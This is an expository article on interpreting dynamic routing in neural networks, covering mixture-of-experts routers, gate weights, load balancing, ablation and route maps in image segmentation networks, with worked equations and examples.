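# Interpreting Dynamic Routing in Neural Networks: Gates, Routing Visualisations and Their Limits

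## How networks route their inputs, and what explaining a route means

A neural network is a long calculation whose adjustable numbers, called parameters, are set by training on examples. Most networks put every input through the same steps. In a network with dynamic routing, a small learned component, called a router or gate, chooses which parts of the network process each input. Engineers adopted dynamic routing mostly because it saves computation. Even a very large network needs fairly little computation to run if each input uses only a small part of it.

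Dynamic routing also seems to help people who want to know how neural networks reach their answers. A router's choices are discrete and few compared with everything else that happens inside a network, so software can record and draw them. *Dynamic Neural Networks*, a survey by Han, Huang and colleagues (2021), lists interpretability among the advantages of these designs. An observer can see which components an input activates, and the survey suggests that this "may shed light on interpreting the decision process". How much it helps depends on what exactly one wants explained.

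### Layers, tokens and hidden states

A neural network is made up of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them with its parameters and passes a new list to the next layer. Language models first split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and many image models treat small patches of the picture as tokens. At every layer, each token (or image region) has its own list of numbers, called its hidden state. The individual numbers have no predefined meaning. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, a token passes through 61 layers and the hidden state that a layer reads is 7,168 numbers long, according to the company's report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

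Nearly all current language models are Transformers, whose layers each have two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, so that the hidden state of "bank" includes information from a nearby "river" or "loan". A feed-forward network then transforms each hidden state separately. Deng (2026) points out in *From Mixtral to Kimi K3* that the hidden state already contains the relevant context by this stage. Routers in language models usually sit between attention and the feed-forward network, so the same word can take different routes in different sentences.

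A layer normally adds its result to the hidden state rather than replacing it, so if a layer contributes nothing, the hidden state passes through unchanged.

### Forms of dynamic routing

In a static network, "every input triggers an identical sequence of operations" (McGill and Perona, 2017, *Deciding How to Decide*), so a clear photograph of a horse takes as much computation as a blurred one of a horse behind a fence. McGill and Perona built image classifiers with junctions. At each junction, a small routing network computes a score for every outgoing path, and the signal follows the path with the highest score. On a mixture of recoloured handwritten digits and small photographs, these classifiers were more accurate than static ones of matching design with the same computing budget. Their layers and branches also came to handle distinct categories of image, although nobody had assigned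 the categories, and results like these make routes look like explanations.

The plainest gate is a switch on a single layer. If $x_\ell$ is the hidden state that enters layer $\ell$, $F_\ell$ is the layer's calculation and $G_\ell$ is the gate, then

$$x_{\ell+1} = x_\ell + G_\ell(x_\ell)\,F_\ell(x_\ell), \qquad G_\ell(x_\ell) \in \{0,1\}.$$

When the gate outputs 0, the network skips the layer. A close relative is the early exit, which skips everything after a certain point. Here the designer attaches small classifiers to intermediate layers, and the network stops as soon as one of them is confident enough. Montello, Güldenring and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Dynamic Neural Networks*, give a popular measure of confidence, the entropy of the predicted probabilities $y_c$:

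$$H(y) = \sum_c y_c \log \frac{1}{y_c}.$$

A prediction of 95% "horse" and 5% "deer" has an entropy of about 0.20 (using natural logarithms), while an even split has an entropy of about 0.69. With a threshold of 0.3, the network would stop after the first prediction and continue after the second.

Other gates control how much detail the network processes. A resolution-adaptive network first processes a coarse version of the image and computes fine detail only if its early prediction has low confidence. Some image Transformers drop or merge tokens so that later layers have fewer to process. In capsule networks, routing is a matter of degree. A capsule is a small group of neurons whose joint output is a vector, and it sends most of that output to the capsules in the next layer whose outputs agree with it.

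The last design is the mixture of experts (MoE), a layer with several parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a router that chooses among them. *Depth-Aware Sensitivity Analysis of Mixture-of-Experts Models via Magnitude-Based Expert Masking* (2026) traces the idea to work in the early 1990s by Jacobs and colleagues and by Jordan and Jacobs. Early versions ran every expert and blended their outputs, so they saved no computation. Modern versions run only a few experts for each token.

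### Mixture of experts as the common case

Today, questions about how a large language model routes its inputs are almost always about experts. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* catalogues the designs of new language models. Of its 23 entries dated October or November 2026, 18 are mixtures of experts, and the other five each have 33 billion parameters or fewer.

The number of experts has grown quickly. Mixtral 8x22B and Grok-1, both from 2024, had 8 experts per layer and ran 2 of them, according to a list of configurations in *MoRE* (2026). Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 896. According to its technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active for any one token.

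| Model | Routed experts per layer | Of these, run per token | Shared experts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B (2024) | 8 | 2 | none | *MoRE* |
| Tencent Hy4 (November 2026) | 256 | 8 | 1 | Raschka |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 384 | 6 | 1 | *DeepSeek-V4* |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 896 | 16 | 2 | Deng |

The growth in the number of experts makes it impractical to inspect every possible route. Choosing two of eight experts gives 28 possible pairs, which a person could inspect one by one. A single layer of DeepSeek-V4-Pro allows about four trillion sets of six.

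Shared experts run for every token. *Rethinking Routing Exploration in Modern Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) gives the usual rationale that they capture common features and leave the routed experts free to learn specialised ones. Because the router doesn't select them, shared experts don't appear in a record of routing choices, even though they contribute to every output.

Any role an expert has develops during training and depends on the size of the experts, the routing rule and the data, as ElKady, Radwan and Raza (2026) stress in *Mixture-of-Experts*. Nobody assigns one expert to law and another to Python, though the word "expert" may suggest this. The degree to which an expert handles a distinct kind of input or performs a distinct operation is usually called its specialisation, and it may be very low. Each expert belongs to a single layer, so expert 7 in layer 10 has nothing to do with expert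 7 in layer 11. A token's route, or expert path, is therefore a list with one set of experts for each layer. Each layer has its own router, but the routers' choices are related because the experts that run in one layer alter the hidden state that the next router receives.

### The equations, and four experts

The calculation inside a mixture-of-experts layer is short. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) sets it out in the form that most current models share. Let $h$ be a token's hidden state and $W$ a learned matrix with one row for each expert. The router first computes a score for every expert:

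$$r = W h.$$

Each score $r_i$ is the dot product of the hidden state with row $i$ of the matrix, so it is high when the hidden state points in roughly the direction of that row. The router then keeps the $k$ experts with the highest scores (top-k routing). Call this set $T$. A softmax turns the scores of the selected experts into gate weights, which are positive and sum to one:

$$g_i = \frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_{j \in T} e^{r_j}} \quad \text{for } i \in T.$$

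Finally the selected experts process the hidden state, and the layer adds up their outputs $E_i(h)$, each multiplied by its gate weight:

$$y = \sum_{i \in T} g_i\,E_i(h).$$

Suppose a layer has four experts, A, B, C and D, which score 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0 for some token. The layer runs only the top two, A and B. Since $e^{2.0}$ is about 7.39 and $e^{1.0}$ is about 2.72, A gets a gate weight of 7.39/10.11, or 0.73, and B gets 0.27.

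A gate weight alone doesn't show how much an expert matters for a token, because the output it multiplies can be large or small. An expert's contribution, the size of what it adds to the layer's output, is its gate weight times the norm (length) of its output. If A's output has norm 1 and B's has norm 10, B contributes more for this token, even though A's gate weight is nearly three times as large.

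| Expert | Score | Gate weight | Norm of output | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.73 | 1 | 0.73 |
| B | 1.0 | 0.27 | 10 | 2.7 |
| C | 0.5 | does not run | – | – |
| D | −1.0 | does not run | – | – |

Expert B adds almost four times as much as expert A, despite its smaller gate weight. This can happen because only the product of an expert's weight and its output reaches the rest of the network. A picture that coloured the experts by gate weight would show A as the larger contributor.

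Gate weights also depend on conventions, so a weight of 0.7 need not reflect the same degree of preference in two different models. ElKady and colleagues describe two conventions in common use. Some models apply the softmax to all the experts before the selection and keep the resulting weights. In the example, this would give A 0.61 and B 0.22, while the remaining 0.17 goes to experts that never run. Others renormalise over the selected experts, as above, so that the layer's output does not shrink when the softmax spreads weight across many experts. DeepSeek-V4 replaces the exponential with the square root of the softplus, which grows much more slowly. After renormalisation over A and B, the same two scores would give weights of 0.56 and 0.44.

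Contribution is a better guide than gate weight to what an expert adds, but it measures only size. The outputs of experts A and B might point in opposite directions and partly cancel, or later layers might not use the direction of B's output.

### What an explanation of a route can claim

Suppose someone shows a diagram in which the word "horse" goes to experts A and B, and offers it as an explanation. They might be claiming any of the following:

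- that A and B are the experts that ran;
- that the router chose them for some particular reason, for instance because "horse" is an animal word;
- that the choice made a difference, so that the network would have answered otherwise if other experts had run.

Only the claim about which experts ran can be read from a log. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the log has 366 entries per token, six for each of 61 layers, all exact. In that respect, routing is more transparent than most of what happens in a neural network. Problems arise when people treat the log as evidence for the other two claims.

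The router chose A and B because they had the highest scores. This explanation is true and complete but nearly useless, because in a real model each score sums thousands of products of numbers that mean nothing by themselves. A useful explanation would identify the property of the input that raised the score. A log gives hints, because it shows which other tokens went to A. But if those tokens are "horse", "cow" and "sheep", the property might be that they are animals, that they are short nouns, or that they tend to follow "the". Telling these possibilities apart requires varying the input and checking whether the route changes.

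We can also know exactly why a router made its choice and learn very little from it. In the first three mixture-of-experts layers of DeepSeek-V4, a fixed hash function picks the experts from the token's ID. Anyone can look up this rule, but it is arbitrary and doesn't explain what the chosen experts do with the token.

Whether sending "horse" to B made a difference depends on what would have happened if it had gone elsewhere. C might have produced nearly the same output, in which case the choice of B didn't matter, however regularly it occurs. A record of the actual run can't show this, so someone has to change the route, or switch an expert off, and compare the answers.

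This comparison also gives a test for explanations in general. An explanation is faithful if it matches what the network computed, and we can test this by checking whether it correctly predicts the effect of changing the network or its input. A diagram can be an accurate record but not a faithful explanation if its author infers reasons or effects from it that the test does not support.

### Balancing, ablation and features

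One reason for a router's choices has nothing to do with the content of the input. Early in training, as ElKady and colleagues explain, a router tends to favour the few experts that happen to perform well. Those experts then receive most of the training, improve further and attract still more tokens, until a model with 128 experts in effect uses a handful. This state is routing collapse. Load balancing is the training pressure that prevents it by spreading tokens over the experts. One widely used form adds a penalty to the training objective:

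$$\alpha\,N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i P_i,$$

where $N$ is the number of experts, $f_i$ is the share of tokens that go to expert $i$, $P_i$ is the average probability that the router gives it, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. ElKady and colleagues are frank about the price: some tokens end up with experts that are not their best match.

A newer method gives each expert a bias that rises while the expert is underused. The router adds this bias to the scores when it selects experts, but not when it computes the gate weights. In the example, a bias of 0.6 on C would raise its score from 0.5 to 1.1, just above B's. A and C would then run, with weights of 0.82 and 0.18. The log would show that the token went to C, and the router would have selected C because it had been underused during training.

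Ablation is the standard way to find out what difference a part makes. An experimenter removes the part or sets its output to zero, then measures what changes. With routers, the result depends on how the expert is removed. If the experimenter zeroes the output of B, A runs alone at its old weight of 0.73. If the experimenter instead bars the router from selecting B, C takes the free place, and the weights become 0.82 for A and 0.18 for C. The first method measures what B's output was contributing and the second measures whether B is replaceable, so an expert can matter a good deal by one measure and hardly at all by the other.

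*Lit Up but Not Needed* (2026) shows how far routing logs and ablation results can diverge. Kimi-VL, a model that handles both images and text, balances its experts with a bias of the kind just described. It has 144 "vision-exclusive" experts, which are in effect reserved for image tokens. Removing them lowers the model's performance by at most 2 points, although on a diagram they would look like a module for vision. With the bias set to zero, only 53 remained, so most of the apparent module was a product of load balancing.

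Kimi-VL and a second model, Gemma-4, match on two routing statistics but depend on their experts to very different degrees. Without its bias, Kimi-VL concentrates its image tokens on as few experts as Gemma-4 does, and the share of exclusive experts is 3.2% in both. But silencing every expert at the image positions lowers Kimi-VL's score by 3.8 points and Gemma-4's by 25.5.

A part of a network is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated concepts, and monosemantic if it responds to only one. An expert that ran for both French verbs and chemical formulas would be polysemantic, and a short label such as "French verbs" would describe only some of the inputs it handles. Hidden states are hard to label for the same reason, since a single number in them typically helps represent many concepts.

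A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for dealing with this. It is a second network, trained to split a hidden state into many features, few of them active at once, from which it can rebuild the original as closely as possible. The hope is that each feature will be close to monosemantic. For routers the tool has a particular attraction, because the scores are linear in the hidden state. If the autoencoder writes the hidden state approximately as a sum of feature directions $d_f$ with strengths $a_f$, then, apart from a constant, the score of expert $i$ is approximately

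$$r_i \approx \sum_f a_f\,(w_i \cdot d_f),$$

where $w_i$ is the expert's row in the matrix $W$. The score breaks up into one term per feature, and the largest terms are candidates for the reason behind the choice. They are only candidates, since the reconstruction is imperfect and a person or another model still has to work out what each feature stands for.

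## Why routes that depend on context and scale are hard to interpret

Routers are linear, meaning that they only multiply the hidden state by a matrix. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) concludes from this that any pattern in the routes must come from a pattern in the hidden states. To explain why a token went to expert A, one would have to explain what its hidden state represents, and nobody can yet do that in general, even for networks without routers.

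### Similar hidden states, similar scores

Their Proposition 1 limits how far apart the scores of two tokens can be. Take the hidden states of many tokens at one layer and find the $r$ directions that account for most of their size (a singular value decomposition does this). Let $\Pi_r$ be the operation that keeps only the part of a vector along those main directions. If $W$ is the router's matrix and $I$ leaves a vector unchanged, any two of the hidden states satisfy

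$$\|W h_i - W h_j\| \le \|W\Pi_r\|\,\|\Pi_r(h_i - h_j)\| + \|W(I-\Pi_r)(h_i-h_j)\|.$$

To prove the bound, we split the difference between the two hidden states into a part along the main directions and a remainder, multiply both by $W$, and apply the triangle inequality. The factor $\|W\Pi_r\|$ is the most the router can stretch a vector in the main directions. When hidden states vary little outside those directions, the remainder term is small, so two tokens with nearby hidden states must get similar scores.

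This bound would hold for any matrix, trained or not. It is also loose in practice. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, one of the models examined, the actual differences in scores fall far below it. How closely scores follow hidden states therefore has to be measured.

Wang and colleagues compared hidden states with scores at the middle layer of five language models. For every pair of tokens in 16 passages of web text, they plotted the distance between the hidden states against the distance between the scores. The points form a triangle. At its tip, both the hidden states and the scores are close. The triangle widens further out because tokens with very different hidden states can get either very different scores or nearly the same ones.

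The paper's abstract calls hidden-state similarity "both necessary and sufficient" to explain similarity in expert use. The triangle supports only "sufficient". If similarity were necessary, tokens with distant hidden states could never share experts, but the plots show that some do. The paper later acknowledges this by describing the relationship as many-to-one.

Two tokens sent to the same expert may have little in common, because the router's scores depend on only part of each hidden state. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (Ye, Yuan and Sharkey, 2026) splits each hidden state into a part that affects the scores and a part that the router's weight matrix maps to zero. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, a language model with 30 billion parameters, a hidden state has 2,048 dimensions and each router has 128 rows, one per expert. The part that affects the scores can therefore have at most 128 dimensions,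 which leaves at least 1,920 in which two tokens can differ by any amount without changing a single score.

Ye and colleagues also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the router's top choice from each part. The invisible part had, by construction, no influence on the current layer's top expert, but a probe could still predict that expert from it about 67% of the time because the two parts are correlated. A property can therefore predict the route well without being one that the router uses, which is a problem for anyone who labels experts by the properties that correlate with them. Across six models, the language of the text, the identity of the token and its position were easier to recover from the invisible part than from the other part. Some of that advantage may come from size, because the invisible part in Qwen3-30B-A3B has fifteen times as many dimensions.

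### Near ties

Proposition 1 guarantees that similar hidden states get similar scores, but they can still take different routes because the router selects experts by rank. Suppose two experts are nearly tied for the last place in the selection. They score 2.00 and 1.99 for one token, and 1.99 and 2.00 for a nearly identical token. The scores have hardly changed, but a different expert runs.

In an appendix experiment, Wang and colleagues kept only the 1,200 main directions of the hidden states, out of 2,048, and checked which experts the routers then ranked highest. The top expert mostly stayed the same, but the sixth-ranked expert changed for more than 40% of tokens. Some of these changes may be harmless swaps of rank within the selected set. Still, Wang and colleagues call the directions beyond the first 1,200 negligible in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, so a part of the hidden state that is too small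 to matter for the bound can change the lower places in the ranking.

In *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, Tran Huu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) describe how top-k routing divides the input space into regions, each with its own fixed set of experts. The layer's output varies smoothly within a region but can jump at a boundary, even between inputs that are arbitrarily close. Nearly all of the space close to a boundary lies near a tie between just two experts, one selected and one not. They also prove that an input drifting at random will eventually cross a boundary, and that the first one it crosses will almost surely be a two-way tie.

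In a large model, rounding errors are enough to change a token's route. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, ran Qwen3-30B-A3B on the same text in two software systems, one built for generating text and one for training. The parameters were identical, but the systems do arithmetic slightly differently. About 10% of the routers' selections differed, and 94% of tokens got a different expert in at least one of the 48 layers, so the complete route of those tokens depends partly on which system ran the model.

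Near ties in routing seem to become more common as the number of experts grows. In *MoE Pretraining*, Xin (2026) trained small models with 8 to 64 experts per layer, holding total size and computation per token fixed. Xin counted a decision as a near tie if the gap between the scores of the last selected expert and the first rejected one was under 1% of the spread of that token's scores. Xin also trained each model a second time with the same data and starting parameters, changing only how the work was divided between processes, which alters the order in which the computer adds numbers.

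| Experts per layer | Run per token | Near ties early in training | Decisions that differ between the two finished models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 2.7% | 68% |
| 16 | 4 | 6.6% | 94% |
| 32 | 8 | 11.9% | 100% |
| 64 | 16 | 23.3% | 100% |

In the first steps of training, almost all the decisions that changed between runs were near ties. These changes then altered what each expert learned, and the differences spread to decisions that had not been close. The finished models performed equally well, and their predictions differed no more with 64 experts than with 8. Xin infers that many small experts are interchangeable. A label such as "expert 12 handles dates" therefore applies to only one set of trained parameters, and a second run of the same recipe may have no such expert. These models had only about 25 million parameters and received little training, so the percentages may not hold for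 large models.

### What load balancing hides

Proposition 2 concerns load balancing. Wang and colleagues write each hidden state as $h_i = \mu + \xi_i$, where $\mu$ is a component that all the tokens share and $\xi_i$ is whatever distinguishes token $i$. The $\xi_i$ average to zero. With $N$ tokens and $E$ experts, a simplified balancing penalty is the squared distance between the router's average probabilities and an even split:

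$$L = \left\| \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{softmax}(W h_i) - \frac{1}{E}\mathbf{1} \right\|^2,$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a list of $E$ ones. If the scores are small, the softmax is almost linear. An expert's probability is then roughly $1/E$ plus $1/E$ times the amount by which its score exceeds the average score. Averaging over the tokens cancels the $\xi_i$, and only the effect of $\mu$ is left. The penalty is close to zero when $\mu$ adds the same amount to every expert's score. Adding a constant to every score changes neither the ranking nor the gate weights, so at that point the shared component has no influence on the route.

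Suppose the shared component adds 3.0 to the score of expert A and 1.0 to the scores of B, C and D. Every token is then biased towards A, and the penalty is high. Training can remove the imbalance by changing the router until the shared component adds 1.5 to all four scores. The route then depends only on what distinguishes one token from another.

A property can be present in every hidden state, and important for the model's answer, without affecting the routes. If all the tokens come from legal documents, "legal" is part of $\mu$, and a well-balanced router would send them to different experts based on other properties. The pressure to use experts evenly therefore partly determines which properties the routes reflect.

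The proof covers a router trained only to balance its load. Real routers are also trained to help predict text, so the authors expect the effect to be partial. They find signs of it in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI whose training included a balancing penalty. Its hidden states grow more alike in the deeper layers, but after layer 11 its router scores do not, and the routers respond less to the direction that the tokens share. Trinity-Mini-Base, which balances its experts without a penalty, does not suppress the shared direction in this way. This comparison is weak evidence because the two models also had different optimisers, and Trinity's hidden states do not become more alike with depth, so there is less of a shared direction to suppress.

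Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026) ran a more controlled experiment in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*. They trained two models of a billion parameters from the same starting point. One used the balancing penalty and a small penalty on large scores, and the other used adjustable biases, which do not alter the router's matrix. Depending on the layer, the average cosine similarity between the matrix's rows was 0.57 to 0.63 with the penalties and 0.13 to 0.32 with the biases.

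Ahrac and colleagues attribute the difference to how each row is updated. Prediction errors on a token adjust only the rows of the experts that ran, whereas the balancing penalty adjusts every row on every token, in the direction of that token's hidden state. All the rows can therefore acquire the same average component, which adds the same amount to every score, as Proposition 2 requires.

What counts as shared depends on which tokens the penalty averages over. A small batch may come entirely from one domain, and then the domain itself is part of $\mu$. *Demons in the Detail* (2025) offers evidence of this. It compares models balanced over small batches with models balanced over the whole training batch, and finds clear specialisation by domain only in the latter. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a similar contrast between balancing within each sequence and balancing over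 a batch. So whether an observer finds a "code expert" can depend on how engineers set up the balancing.

### The same word in different contexts

Wang and colleagues tested the effect of context by placing the word "apple" in an everyday passage and in a passage about programming, and recording which experts of gpt-oss-20b processed it. The two sets of experts overlapped heavily in the first layer and less in later layers. A six-token sentence placed in everyday and medical contexts gave a similar result. The overlap is probably high in the first layer because attention has mixed in little of the surrounding text by then.

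One word and one sentence in a single model illustrate the effect more than they measure it, and an earlier study of a model called OpenMoE reported the opposite, that routing depends on the token and hardly on its context. Wang and colleagues suspect that OpenMoE had too little training. *Seeing but Not Thinking* (2026) suggests that the way OpenMoE balanced its experts may also have contributed. It balanced them within small batches, whose tokens often came from one domain. This would keep the router from using the domain and leave it little except the token to base its choice on.

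If the "apple" result is typical, a list of the words an expert processes most often may describe first-layer experts fairly well. Such a list could mislead for deeper experts, because it leaves out the contexts that affected the routing.

### Counting the routes

A layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B selects 8 of 128 experts, and there are

$$\binom{128}{8} \approx 1.43 \times 10^{12}$$

ways to do so, or about 1.4 trillion. The model has 48 such layers, so the number of conceivable routes is about $10^{583}$. Recording only the highest-scoring expert in each layer still leaves about $10^{101}$.

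A model can't use more than a tiny part of this space, and its routers do not choose independently. In *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, Labzin and Dzhalilov (2026) found that a single linear rule, applied from layer to layer, accounts for 39% to 71% of the variation in the part of the hidden state that the next router reads. But even the routes that do occur are too many to study one at a time. In *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts*, Gu, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2026) recorded only the top expert in each layer of a much smaller model, with 24 layers of 16 experts. They observed 6.26 million distinct routes among 7.18 million tokens, or fewer than 1.2 tokens per route.

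Gu and colleagues measured an entropy of 22.2 bits for the observed routes, close to the roughly 22.8 bits it would be if every token had its own route. This is a better measure of clustering than the one they emphasise, which is that tokens occupy a small fraction of the roughly $10^{29}$ possible routes, because seven million tokens can occupy at most seven million routes. Some routes recur often enough to show a pattern, but most complete routes have only one or two examples from which to guess what their tokens have in common. Researchers therefore shorten the route to a few layers or group similar routes together, and their findings depend partly on how they do this.

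### Patterns at different scales

A pattern that holds across a corpus may not hold for a single passage or token. With perfectly even use, each expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B would process 8/128 of all tokens, or 6.25%. An expert that processed 12.5% of the tokens in computer code would have twice that load on code, and would stand out on a chart as a code expert. Yet seven out of eight code tokens would not reach it. If code made up a tenth of the corpus and the expert's overall load were average, 80% of the tokens it processed would not be code.

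Wang and colleagues find regularities in routing at the coarse level. They compared 100 passages of web text with 100 passages of mathematics, and passages with similar average hidden states used the experts in similar proportions. Hidden states were less similar between the two collections than within each one, which is enough to explain why charts of whole corpora show specialisation by domain. The regularity weakens at finer levels. In some models, dissimilar passages may or may not use similar experts. They also find that different models' solutions to the same maths problem activate quite different experts, and that routing on a prompt doesn't predict routing during the answer. *RouterInterp* (2026) suggests one reason, the superposed specialisation hypothesis, which holds that each expert covers many unrelated narrow topics.

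Depth also makes routes harder to interpret, because switching experts in one layer can change which experts are chosen in later layers. *Admissible Perturbations in Piecewise-Smooth Computation* (Qinyou Wang, 2026) traces an unusually clear case in the base version of Qwen3-30B-A3B. Two experts at layer 25 were exactly tied for one token. A tiny update to the model's parameters switched the choice from one to the other, and twelve later routing decisions changed. Restoring the original expert reversed all twelve changes, and forcing the other expert in the original model reproduced them.

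The case came from a search for failures, so it doesn't show how often such cascades happen, and the model's top prediction stayed the same throughout. But it does show the limits of explaining a route one layer at a time. An observer might search the text's meaning for twelve separate reasons for the twelve changes, when all of them followed from one broken tie.

Adjacent layers are also linked through the part of the hidden state that the current router cannot use. Ye and colleagues found that this part predicts the next layer's top expert about 65% to 75% of the time, against about 35% for the part the router can use. They conclude that experts convert information the current router cannot use into a form the next one can, and that the usable part contains almost no information about the next choice. The second conclusion is too strong, because random guessing in models with 32 to 128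 experts would succeed at most about 3% of the time, so 35% accuracy indicates a good deal of information.

In resolution-adaptive image networks, routing also determines the level of detail at which an image is processed, so an explanation of a route has to account for scale. A horse that fills the frame might need only a coarse version of the image, while the same horse in the distance might also need the fine detail. The routes would then differ because of the horse's size in the image, but someone comparing them could easily conclude that the network had recognised something different.

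The regions that a gate acts on also change with resolution. Dividing a 224 × 224 pixel image into 32-pixel squares gives 49 regions, and using 16-pixel squares gives 196. Each coarse decision therefore covers four fine regions, which might contain an ear, a fence post, some grass and some sky. A map of the coarse decisions would mark the whole square but would not show which of the four regions had raised the gate's score.

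## Maps of routes in image networks

Image researchers were already drawing routes in 2018. Some drew the gates built into a network, while others took an ordinary network, in which every part runs for every image, and worked out a route through it after training. The pictures look much the same, but a drawing of built-in gates accurately records which parts of the network ran, whereas a route worked out afterwards may partly be a product of the method that found it.

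### A network that chooses its resolution

In *Learning Dynamic Routing for Semantic Segmentation*, Li, Song and colleagues (2020) built a network whose gates control the resolution at which it processes an image. Semantic segmentation assigns every pixel to a category, such as road, car or pedestrian. This is difficult in street scenes because a bus may fill half the picture while a distant pedestrian covers a few pixels.

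A few fixed layers first shrink the image to a quarter of its original width and height. The rest of the network forms a grid with 16 or 33 layers as columns and four resolutions as rows (1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32 of the original). Each point of the grid holds a cell, which transforms the image features, and a gate. Up to three paths lead from each point to the next layer, at half, the same or double the current resolution.

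At each point, the network adds up whatever has arrived from the previous layer. The gate then computes one number $G$ for each outgoing path and converts it into a strength:

$$\alpha_{s\to j} = \max\bigl(0,\ \tanh(G_{s\to j})\bigr), \qquad j \in \{s/2,\ s,\ 2s\},$$

where $s$ is the current resolution and $j$ the next one. The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. Suppose the gate computes 0.8 for half resolution, −0.3 for the same resolution and 1.5 for double. The strengths are then 0.66, 0 and 0.91, so the middle path closes and the other two carry the cell's output, each multiplied by its strength. If all three paths close, the network skips the cell and passes its input on unchanged.

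Unlike experts under top-k routing, the paths don't compete with one another. Li and colleagues also tried a softmax, which makes the three strengths sum to one, but the network scored 74.1% with it and 76.1% without it. The score measures the overlap between predicted and true areas, averaged over categories. A softmax would also have made poor maps, since it never outputs exactly zero and so never closes a path.

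Left alone, the network keeps most paths open. Li and colleagues therefore added a term for computing cost to the training objective:

$$L = \lambda_1 L_N + \lambda_2\left(\frac{C_{\text{open}}}{C_{\text{all}}} - \mu\right)^2.$$

Here $L_N$ is the segmentation error, $C_{\text{open}}$ the expected computation of the open paths, $C_{\text{all}}$ the computation of the whole grid, and $\mu$ the target fraction. The tightest of three budgets cut the average computation from 119.5 to 44.9 billion operations per image and lowered the score from 76.1% to 72.8%. A closed path on a map may therefore mean that the path was useless for the image, or only that it helped too little to justify its computation. The same photograph can have a different map under each budget.

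Li and colleagues diagram the routes for three images, with red lines marking where the routes differ. They suggest that the network can ignore fine early detail when an image contains large objects, but may need that detail, and higher resolution throughout, when the objects are small. An image with both large and small objects uses both patterns.

Only a small part of the route differs between images. Li and colleagues built a fixed network from the paths that stayed open in over 95% of runs, which uses the same paths for every image.

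| Budget | Score, dynamic routes | Score, fixed network | Operations, dynamic: average (range), billions | Operations, fixed, billions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72.8% | 71.6% | 44.9 (43.5–48.2) | 41.6 |
| B | 73.8% | 73.0% | 58.7 (56.8–63.5) | 53.7 |
| C | 74.6% | 73.2% | 66.6 (64.3–71.6) | 57.1 |

The fixed networks use 86% to 93% as much computation as the dynamic ones use on average, and score only 0.8 to 1.4 points lower. The routes vary, and the variation seems to help a little, but a diagram that highlights the differences in red makes them look more important than they are.

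The gate also averages its input over the whole image before selecting a route. A street scene with a nearby bus and a distant pedestrian therefore gets a single route, and the map can't show which of the two kept the high-resolution paths open.

### Making the routes differ

Two years later, Botos, Bibi and colleagues, including Li, reported in *Diversified Dynamic Routing for Vision Tasks* (2022) that the original network tends to use the same parts for every image. They addressed this by rewarding the network for having several distinct kinds of route.

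They write the gate strengths for an image $x$ as one long list $A(x)$, with 183 entries in the street-scene network. Every 50 training steps, a standard clustering algorithm sorts the lists of all training images into $K$ groups, each with a centre $\mu_k$. Between these updates, training minimises an extra term:

$$L_{\text{cluster}} = \max\left(0,\ m + \frac{\|A(x)-\mu(x)\|}{2\sigma^2} + \log \sum_{\mu_k \neq \mu(x)} e^{-\|A(x)-\mu_k\|/2\sigma^2}\right).$$

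Here $\mu(x)$ is the centre nearest to the image's route, $m$ is a margin, and $\sigma^2$ is the average squared distance between a route and its nearest centre. The middle term pulls each route towards its own centre, and the last term pushes it away from the other centres. The penalty vanishes once the separation is large enough.

The method separates the routes. In a network for detecting objects in everyday photographs, trained with a computing budget and three clusters, the average distance between cluster centres was 0.8, compared with 0.2 for the original design. Distances within clusters stayed at 0.3. Botos and colleagues looked at the five images closest to each centre. One group showed meals, another outdoor scenes and things with wheels, and the last electronic devices, although nobody had labelled the images by group.

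The training objective forces separate clusters to form, and the researchers set their number to two, three or four. The detection score hardly changes with the number (35.1, 35.0 and 34.9), so it gives no reason to treat three as the natural count or to conclude that the network has discovered three kinds of photograph. The five images nearest a centre are the most typical of their group, so readers can learn little from them about images near the border between groups.

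The labels might also be wrong. These gates choose resolutions, and photographs of meals are often close-ups, while outdoor scenes often contain small, distant things, so object size could produce the same groups as subject matter. Botos and colleagues report a controlled study with known groups, in which the method recovered the group labels with 98.2% accuracy, so the clusters can reflect real divisions in the data. To find out which division they reflect in the everyday photographs, someone would have to compare close-up and distant views of the same subject.

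Accuracy improved modestly. Under a budget, the street-scene score rose from 72.7% to 73.5%, averaged over three runs. When the clusters were updated less often, the routes no longer depended on the image. Gates alone evidently don't produce varied routes, and a training method that forces variety also affects how the map looks.

### Two hummingbirds and an electric ray

Another line of work started from networks with parallel paths. *Context-Aware Multipath Networks* (2019) includes drawings that show each dataset taking a different combination of paths through a network trained jointly on several datasets. Datasets differ in many ways at once, so these drawings don't show which differences the gates respond to. In *End-to-end Data-Dependent Routing in Multi-Path Neural Networks*, Tissera, Wijesinghe and colleagues (2021) went further by comparing individual images.

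They joined two copies of a standard image classifier and let information cross between them at several depths. At each crossing, each path computes two gate strengths that sum to one. If $X_1$ and $X_2$ are the features on the two paths and $g_{ij}$ is the strength from path $i$ to path $j$, the features that continue are

$$Y_j = g_{1j}X_1 + g_{2j}X_2.$$

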